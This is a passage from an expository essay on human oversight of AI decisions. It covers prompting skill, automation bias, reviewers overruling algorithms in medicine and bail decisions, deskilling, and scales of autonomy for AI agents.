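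Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher test scores would lead to better results with real users. A later evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, summarised in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, found that in more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendation was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the description included friends or relatives who played the symptoms down. A skilled operator would leave such remarks out, or say that they came from someone with no medical training.

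### A formula for skill and capacity

If machines improve, skilled operators may matter less. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, set out a simple formula for this:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Q is the quality of the result, from 0 to 1. θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill at writing prompts (requests to the model), and x is the effort the user puts into them. The term exp(−θsx) is how far the result falls short of perfect, and it shrinks as capacity, skill or effort increases.

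Each unit of effort costs the user k, so a sensible user stops when one more unit would add less than k to the quality. At that point exp(−θsx) equals k/(θs), which means that the best quality worth working for is:

Q = 1 − k/(θs)

This holds only if θs is greater than k. Otherwise the effort isn't worthwhile from the start, and the user makes none.

Suppose k is 0.05, and compare a user whose skill is 0.2 with one whose skill is 0.8:

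| Model capacity (θ) | Quality, skill 0.2 | Quality, skill 0.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.188 |

Doubling the model's capacity halves the gap. The less skilled user gains 0.25 and the more skilled user only about 0.06, because she was already close to a perfect result. She still outperforms him, so the amplifier claim remains true, but the benefit of skill shrinks.

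The formula illustrates the amplifier claim but is not evidence for it, because it assumes that quality rises with skill. In this formula, the shrinking gap also depends on an upper limit to quality. Jahani and colleagues call the formula illustrative and also worked out a version without that limit, in which better models still narrow the gap.

### Copying a picture and designing a logo

To find out how much users contribute to the result, Jahani and colleagues ran two experiments with 3,750 participants in total, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for programs that turn text into pictures. In the first, in December 2023, each person tried to match a given picture as closely as possible. In the second, in the summer of 2025, each designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. The researchers randomly assigned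 people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which one they were using. Everyone had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus.

People with DALL-E 3 got better results in both tasks than people with DALL-E 2. They also wrote prompts that were about 24% longer, and the extra words included as high a proportion of nouns and adjectives as the rest. The improvement could therefore have come from the better model, the better prompts or both. To separate these effects, the researchers reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Because the words were the same, any improvement in this test had to come from the model. The rest of the overall gain had to come from how people with DALL-E 3 had adapted their prompts.

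When people copied a picture, the model accounted for about 51% of the gain and the adapted prompts for about 48%. Running the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2 gave no detectable benefit, which suggests that the added detail helped only when the model was good enough to use it. When people designed logos, the model accounted for about 93% of the gain and the adapted prompts for about 7%, which was too little to rule out chance.

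These percentages make the difference between the tasks look larger than it is, because they are shares of different total gains. The better model improved the copies by about 0.19 standard deviations and the logos by about 0.57, so adapted prompts contributed roughly 0.09 to the copies and 0.04 to the logos.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts. The rewriting removed 58% of the better model's advantage when people copied pictures, because it added details that were not in the original. It made no clear difference to the logos. Automatic help with prompts may hinder a user who wants something specific, such as a doctor who needs an answer about one particular patient.

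The results support the amplifier claim only indirectly. They show the effect of adapting prompts to a better model, which ordinary participants managed without training, but they don't show how much better the most skilled people did than the rest. In both experiments, the better model in fact improved the weakest results most, as the formula predicts.

But the formula does not explain the longer prompts. In the worked example, it implies that the more skilled user should reduce her effort from about 5.2 units to 3.5 when she gets the better model, because she needs less effort to get a good result. The less skilled user's effort should stay at about 6.9. If longer prompts take more effort, people increased their effort instead. They may have discovered that DALL-E 3 could follow detailed instructions and decided these were worth writing, whereas the formula treats all effort as the same.

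The logo results are also open to some doubt. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, decided which of two logos met the brief better in nearly 21 million comparisons. The researchers also tried human judges, who often disagreed with one another. Better prompts could have improved the logos in ways the model didn't detect. The researchers had the images scored, so participants never had to choose which of their logos to give to the brewery. In real design work, much of a designer's skill may go into that choice.

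### Educated prompts and educated replies

Anthropic's January 2026 report covers far more people than any experiment, and some of its figures seem to strongly support the amplifier claim. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand users' prompts and its own replies. The average estimates for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. Anthropic concludes that Claude can give sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when users write sophisticated prompts, and suggests that how people prompt a model determines how effective it can be.

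The correlation cannot show that a person gets a better answer by writing a better prompt. It compares national averages, and two measures can be closely related across countries even when they are unrelated across individuals. If one country mostly used Claude for university coursework and another mostly for recipes, both prompts and replies would be more complex in the first, even if no student's answer improved because of a better prompt. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation, so the same mistake, such as overestimating the schooling needed for any text about law, could affect both ratings.

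Most importantly, a complex reply is not necessarily a good one. If a frightened patient asks in plain words what a cyst is, the best reply is also in plain words. A reply that took a medical degree to understand would score higher on Anthropic's measure but be less useful. Claude may match the user's level simply as a courtesy it learned in training, and Anthropic notes that a developer could instruct a model to use simple language with everyone.

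The report's figures on success, which come closer to measuring quality, show no consistent advantage for educated users. In countries where people wrote more educated prompts, Claude judged that it had completed fewer of their tasks successfully. Across American states the relationship was the opposite, but it was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for other differences between the states.

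Anthropic's explanation is that more educated populations attempt harder tasks. That is plausible, since success also fell from 70% on tasks that needed less than a high school education to 66% on college-level tasks. The success rates therefore cannot refute the amplifier claim either. A good surgeon may lose more patients than a mediocre one because she accepts the difficult cases. To find out whether skill improves results, researchers have to give people of different skill the same task.

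### When beginners gain most and when experts do

Workplace experiments disagree about which workers gain from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions by text chat. Their employer gradually introduced an AI tool that read each conversation and suggested what to write next. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained roughly 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did about as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no tool.

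A field experiment in Kenya had nearly the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 small business owners a GPT-4-based assistant that offered business advice. According to the later published version, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit on average. But it made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, and it may have improved the performance of those that had been doing well by more than 15%.

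The most likely reason for the difference is how much each group had to select and adapt. The support tool had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so it gave beginners something like an expert's reply to the customer's problem. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and judging them was fairly easy because they could compare each one with what the customer had just written. A bad suggestion usually led to no more than one extra message.

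Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI assistant how to increase her profits, and it suggests cutting prices, advertising, stocking new goods and opening earlier. Each of these works for some shops, but cutting prices will hurt her if her regular customers would have paid the old price anyway, and the assistant may not know whether they would. She has to pick the suggestion that suits her shop and work out the details, which takes the same knowledge of the business that already made some owners successful.

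The Kenyan evidence fits this explanation. In the published version, the two groups differed in which advice they put into practice, but apparently not in the questions they asked or the advice they received. The explanation in the earlier draft was that struggling owners brought the assistant harder problems. The cause is therefore less certain than the result, which is itself somewhat uncertain because it comes from splitting the sample into groups. The two studies also differ in country, type of work and measure of success, among other things. A better test would be to give some of the owners a single recommended step, explain when it tends to fail, and see whether the gap between strong and weak businesses shrinks.

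Creel, the business law teacher, argues that AI widens the gap between novice and expert. The results from Kenya support him, but those from the support centre don't. His example, an essay, is closer to the shopkeeper's problem than the support agent's, because the writer has to recognise which parts of a draft are worth keeping. So he may be right about essays but wrong about automation in general. The Oxford trial also fits this explanation, since people there did badly at choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

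A tool that drafts the man's discharge letter in the style of the hospital's best consultants would probably help a new doctor most. A tool that lists ten possible concerns about sending him home might help an experienced doctor but lead a new one to order a test for every concern.

### Skill with AI and skill without it

So far "skill" has mostly meant knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or running a shop. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked whether working well with AI is a separate ability. They had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without an AI model.

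Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is:

1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. This lets researchers compare people who answered questions of different difficulty. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Using two abilities predicted people's answers clearly better than using one, so being good with AI involves more than being good at reasoning. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives the improvement as 50.9 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, about five times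 its margin of uncertainty.

People who did well with AI on problems it could solve alone also tended to do well with it on problems it could not, with a correlation of 0.80. So they were not simply passing on its answers, which should have given them an advantage only on the first kind of problem.

According to Riedl and Weidmann, the difference was theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks. People with more of it did better with AI but no better alone. The doctor uses this ability when she realises that the model has no access to the fact that the man lives alone, and adds it to her prompt. The same person also got better replies when they paid more attention to the AI's perspective, so theory of mind is less likely to have been only a sign of some fixed advantage, such as a better education. This does not quite prove cause and effect, because people may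 take more care over their prompts, and do better in other ways too, when a problem interests them.

One analysis suggested that people with no theory of mind would get no benefit from AI (an estimated −0.07). This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible range, from −0.84 to 0.70, includes both substantial harm and substantial help.

People scored 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but a gain over people working alone is human augmentation. King uses "human–AI synergy" more strictly, to mean that the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. Pooled results from many experiments show that synergy in this sense is much rarer than augmentation.

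The study supports the amplifier claim but is evidence against the idea that AI widens gaps. People who were better at the problems did best overall, but people who were worse gained most. The two hypothetical doctors who used a machine for discharge decisions showed the same pattern. However, the reasoning problems were more like customer support than running a shop, because they had right answers, and people can often see why a good answer is right once it is in front of them.

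If medical skill and skill at using AI are separate, a hospital can't assume that its best doctor is also its best operator. A consultant who is excellent at diagnosis may leave much of what she noticed out of her prompt because it seems obvious. A junior colleague might describe the case more fully but fail to see that the model's plan is dangerous. The hospital needs both skills, either in one person or in two who talk to each other.

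People can learn at least part of this skill. Jahani and colleagues' participants adapted their prompts within 25 minutes, and the support agents kept doing better than before even when the AI tool broke down, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that people have to learn when to rely on AI and when to rely on themselves. Learning this takes feedback. A support agent finds out within a minute whether a reply has worked, but the shopkeeper may wait months to see how a price cut has affected her profits, and even then she can't tell what would have happened if she had left her prices alone.

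## What a human reviewer adds to a machine's decisions

An operator has several tasks, but many policies for keeping a person in charge leave only one, which is to approve or overrule the machine's decisions. This review can make the results worse, because reviewers overrule some right answers as well as wrong ones. If the machine is good enough, these mistakes can do more harm than the reviewers' corrections prevent.

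### When review reduces errors

Imagine a machine that decides whether to send each patient home, and a doctor who approves or reverses every decision. The machine is wrong with probability p. The doctor reverses a share d of its wrong decisions and a share f of its right ones. There are only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong one makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. After review, the remaining errors are the wrong decisions she let through, p(1 − d), and the right ones she spoiled, (1 − p)f:

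final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose she reverses 40% of the wrong decisions and only 3% of the right ones. For every 1,000 patients, the results with a poor machine and a better one are:

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 (14.4%) |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 (5.85%) |

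The doctor is equally careful in both rows. But with the better machine, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions she could wrongly overturn, so her review makes the results worse.

Review reduces errors only if she corrects more than she adds, which means that pd must be greater than (1 − p)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

d/f > (1 − p)/p

The reviewer's ratio of d to f is about 13. To improve on the machine's decisions, she needs a ratio above 4 if the machine is wrong 20% of the time, above 19 if it is wrong 5% of the time, and above 99 if it is wrong 1% of the time. At her current ratio, she does more harm than good when the machine's error rate is below about 7%. She helps only if more than half of her reversals are right, and clinicians who depart from a statistical formula often don't meet this standard.

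The formula counts every mistake equally, but a hospital may not want to. Suppose the doctor keeps in ten patients whom the machine would have sent home, and two of them would have got worse. She has corrected two errors and added eight. But if sending home a patient who gets worse is nine times as bad as a needless admission, her review prevented 18 units of harm and caused eight, so it did more good than harm.

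With more than two possible answers, as in diagnosis, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so she needs a higher ratio. Her d and f may also change as the machine improves. The remaining errors may be ones that people also find hard, or absurd ones that any doctor would notice. A hospital can't tell which from the machine's accuracy alone, so it has to measure how its reviewers perform.

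### People with AI against the better of the two

A reviewer who meets this condition improves on the machine's decisions. If their joint decisions are also better than those she would make alone, the pair has achieved human–AI synergy and not just human augmentation.

Augmentation is much more common in experiments than synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a small correction for small samples. This puts essay marks, error rates and completion times on one scale. If people working alone average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 65.

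People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), by the equivalent of about five marks in this example. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), by the equivalent of three or four marks. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis found a similar pattern (0.64 and −0.23), although it covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost none of the same studies. The uncertainty range around the new estimate of the loss includes the old estimate, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. It has not obviously shrunk either, despite the arrival of language models.

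The second comparison uses only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. It could also exaggerate the shortfall slightly, because researchers use the same data to identify the better of the two, and the higher of two measured averages is likely to be a little too high by chance.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace because the studies covered very different people, tasks and systems. More than 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. In the experiments that also tested AI working alone, people gained a lot from AI that outperformed them but little from AI that did worse than they did.

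AI agents did most of the work on the meta-analysis, including choosing the papers and extracting the figures. At each stage, Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers, and a model from another company also checked 30. The model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small and two models can make the same mistake.

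Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments understate how well people can do. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants in any condition what the right answers were. A typical participant came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases. Without finding out which answers were right, participants could hardly learn when to trust the AI.

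In studies without feedback, the human-AI pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17). In studies with feedback, it tended to do slightly better (0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback, 0.30 with it). An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can find out that it was wrong. The 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback could have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks.

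### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow its bad advice.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task. Some had an aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed some of its wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted them and the students knew that the instruments were reliable. Drivers show a similar tendency. The Straits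 Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car run into an object on the road.

If a reviewer accepted every decision the machine made, d and f would both be zero and the error rate would not change. The main harm would come from other people's belief that someone was checking, because they might then let the machine make decisions they would never have let it make without a reviewer.

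Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a broader habit they call cognitive surrender, in which a person stops reasoning and adopts the AI's answer as their own. They distinguish it from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator for a sum. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. About two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others.

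People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those who could use it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it, and their confidence did not clearly fall as they received more wrong answers.

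The 79.8% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot, because some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of anyway, and more than half of the answers from people without it were wrong. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The experiment recorded only answers, so it can't show how many people stopped reasoning and how many reasoned badly and then saw the chatbot give the same answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' larger claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven trick questions are not enough to establish that.

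Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments bears on Berger and colleagues' argument. They randomly chose some people to receive feedback after each question and payment for right answers. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also rejected fewer of its right answers (7.8% against 12.4%). If these rates are treated as d and f, reviewers without feedback or pay would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong more than about 38% of the time. With both, the threshold falls to about 16%. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because some people who rejected a wrong answer gave another wrong one.

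It is impossible to tell how much of this improvement came from the feedback and how much from the money. People also did no better with the chatbot than without it. The paid group was right 64.2% of the time on a question without the chatbot and 63.3% of the time on the questions with it. But the chatbot was designed to be wrong about half the time, so it had little to offer people who were already right more often than that. A real assistant would get many more of these questions right.

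### Losing the skill that review needs

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, an article about people who supervise machines in factories and cockpits. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, and then expect a person to notice when the machine goes wrong and take over. But an operator who rarely does the job by hand will be out of practice when something unusual happens and the job is harder than normal. People are also bad at watching for rare events, and even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for long when almost nothing happens on it.

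Bainbridge concluded that the more reliable a machine is, the more training its operators may need, because the work itself gives them so little practice. She also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually. Their successors would not have that experience, so the system could be less safe a generation later than it seemed when it was new.

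In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during camera examinations of the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI before it was introduced with those done without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one growth of a kind that can become cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Bainbridge would have predicted this fall, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI. The patients before and after may have differed, and the number of examinations also rose, so tiredness could have contributed.

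A randomised experiment supports the related worry that people may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students a GPT-4 chatbot for practice in mathematics. These students did 48% better on practice problems than students with only their textbook and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm. This suggests a tool's effect on skill depends partly on what it leaves the person to do.

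Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people from time to time with the AI switched off. They divide the change in a person's unaided score by the time between tests. If a doctor's score falls from 80 to 74 in six months, her skill is declining by one point a month, even if her results with the AI look excellent. Their results come from a computer simulation, which cannot show how fast real skills decline, but the measure is simple enough for a hospital to use. Airlines already do something similar by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times.

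### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Reviewers can also fail by overruling the machine too often, or in the wrong cases. Angelova and colleagues studied this in a large American city where bail judges receive an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain the defendant. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overruled the recommendation 18% of the time. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

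A judge may overrule the algorithm because she is stricter than its designers, which does not make her a worse predictor. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss a hearing or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, she has chosen worse than the algorithm. If she had followed its ranking and only changed the cut-off, she would have released the same 80 people as the algorithm.

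As in the New York bail study, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigns cases almost at random, the researchers could use the results of judges who release nearly everyone with a low score to estimate how all low-scoring defendants would have behaved. Their findings changed little when they varied the estimation method.

On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose no better than chance when they overruled the algorithm. The 90% who did worse than the algorithm systematically gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant who had been released earlier was arrested for a serious violent crime.

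The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm overruled it about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records. They had about as many years of experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race. These judges are the best evidence that a person can add something to a good algorithm by knowing which extra facts matter.

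A court that wanted to let only these judges overrule the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The data show roughly what share of judges do better, but the estimate for any one judge is too uncertain. The judges also had less chance to learn about the defendant than the doctor has to learn about the man with the chest infection. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. A judge who had questioned the defendant might have learned more, though his manner might also have misled her.

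### Doctors and language models

Doctors can also gain little from an AI that diagnoses better than they do. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose. The typical score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

In the later trial with 70 physicians, by contrast, those who used an AI system did about as well as the system alone. The researchers had designed that system to show where its opinion agreed with the doctor's and where it differed. This may have made its advice harder to ignore, although the two trials also used different cases and scoring. Neither trial found that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone.

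Using more of the AI's advice helps only when the advice is good. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Half received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received advice without errors. The group given errors scored about 73% on average, and the other group about 85%. Bad advice therefore still misled doctors who had taken the course. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better alone.

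Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but even experts are far from a reliable safeguard. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. This supports the amplifier claim, since wrong suggestions misled the experienced radiologists less often.

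Doctors also depart from advice they should follow. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Jason Abaluck and others, which found that differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. They also cite an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not help radiologists make more correct decisions on average, unless the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. A reviewer can add such background information, like the better judges' knowledge of defendants' circumstances.

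### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a reviewer when a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and she argued that a person with little real control over a complex automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way. In her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times, she writes that this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities". The worry about a responsibility gap is that nobody will be to blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone the wrong person is blamed, or one person takes the blame for many.

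A crash in Arizona shows how this can happen. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber had put a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, in the car to take over if the software failed. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and had done too little to keep its safety drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

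Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but the company had given her a job that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as close to impossible. Even a reviewer who pays attention throughout can be treated unfairly. The doctor who reviews 1,000 decisions by the better machine will let through about 30 of its 50 errors, and the hospital can predict that number before she starts. If it blames her for those 30 errors as though she had been careless, it is punishing her for how it designed the job.

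The evidence is weak that people take more care over decisions they have to answer for, though some defend such arrangements on that ground. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to their usual practice after it. Misconduct changed little, so the extra scrutiny made the judges more cautious but not more accurate.

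Advice can also protect a reviewer from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. Advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the advice made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could say they had followed the algorithm. The specialist who sees a harmless cyst where the AI reports cancer has no such excuse if she overrules it and is wrong. When blame falls mainly on those who overrule the machine, reviewers have a reason to let its errors through.

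An employer could try to correct this by rewarding people who think for themselves, but that can go wrong too. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with advice from an AI. An evaluator would recommend some of them for better-paid work. When workers knew that the evaluator could see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's, they did so in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They took less of the AI's advice, apparently because they feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement, but they were no better at choosing which advice to reject.

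The fear was reasonable, because when Almog later asked workers to rate one another, they marked a colleague down slightly more for taking the AI's advice three extra times than for one wrong answer. A hospital that counted overrides to prove that its doctors were really reviewing the machine's decisions would probably increase the number of overrides without improving their quality.

### Arrangements that do better

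Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, on both augmentation and synergy, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation between studies, and they tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons. The finding is plausible, though, because a person who does the whole task alongside a machine has to judge which of two answers is right, and she often can't. Dividing the task lets her do the parts she is better at.

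In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists usually read every X-ray. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues had an AI system score each X-ray for risk. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, with the AI's marks to help them. Radiologists using this procedure found 29% more cancers than those using the usual one, with 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test the AI by itself, so it doesn't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone.

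The formula for review helps explain why choosing which cases to review can reduce errors. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of discharge decisions overall, but rates its confidence in each one. It is wrong in 17% of the fifth with the lowest confidence and in 2% of the rest. If the doctor reviews every case, the error rate rises to 5.85%, as before. If she reviews only the low-confidence fifth, it falls to about 4.1%, because she corrects more errors there than she adds. This works only if low confidence helps predict errors, and she will never see the errors the machine makes with high confidence.

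Sometimes it is better to combine the doctor's and the machine's separate judgements than to have either review the other. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements with a statistical formula. The doctor would record her own estimate of the man's risk before seeing the machine's, and a fixed rule would weigh the two. This keeps whatever she noticed about him without asking her to decide how much to trust the machine. But she would have to accept the result, which many doctors would resist.

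A doctor can also make the decisions while a machine checks them. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported a study of nearly 40,000 visits. A language model checked clinicians' notes as they worked and raised an alert, which they could ignore, when it detected a likely mistake. Independent doctors who examined a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Patients in the two groups reported about the same rate of recovery. Both organisations had an interest in a good result.

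In this arrangement, p is the clinician's error rate instead of the machine's. A false alarm does harm only if she accepts it. Because she has already examined the patient and formed an opinion, she is better placed to reject it than someone who starts from the machine's answer. She also keeps practising her own judgement. As the study went on, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer serious alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it.

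## How much autonomy to grant

A hospital has many options between letting a machine act alone and keeping it out. Penda Health left decisions to its clinicians and had a machine check their notes. A hospital could also let the machine decide and have clinicians check its work, or let it gather the facts and leave everything else to a doctor.

### A level for each function

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots, drew up a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

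A single number can't describe the autonomy of a system that may read every record in the hospital but may not send a letter. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. For the man with the chest infection, a hospital might let an agent read his record without asking anyone and estimate his risk of getting worse. The agent could recommend discharge but leave the decision to the doctor. It could book a nurse's visit by itself but need the doctor's approval to send the discharge letter.

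Parasuraman and his co-authors choose the levels of automation by looking first at the effect on people, including their workload, their grasp of what is going on and the skills they may lose. They then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are. They are more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than risky decisions.

Later experiments mostly support them. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that more automation improved results and reduced workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse. The harm was greatest once the machine was choosing actions rather than only analysing information. A likely reason is that people who no longer have to choose can stop following the situation.

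For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a scale based on what the user does:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
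| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user only when it is stuck or an action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user watches |

The role labels are easy to misread. Feng and his co-authors call only the first role "operator", although whoever sets an agent's task is its operator in the usual sense at every level. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scale alongside an older one on which the AI, rather than the human, is the consultant at level 2. A hospital that buys a "consultant" agent should ask whether staff will consult the agent or the agent will consult staff.

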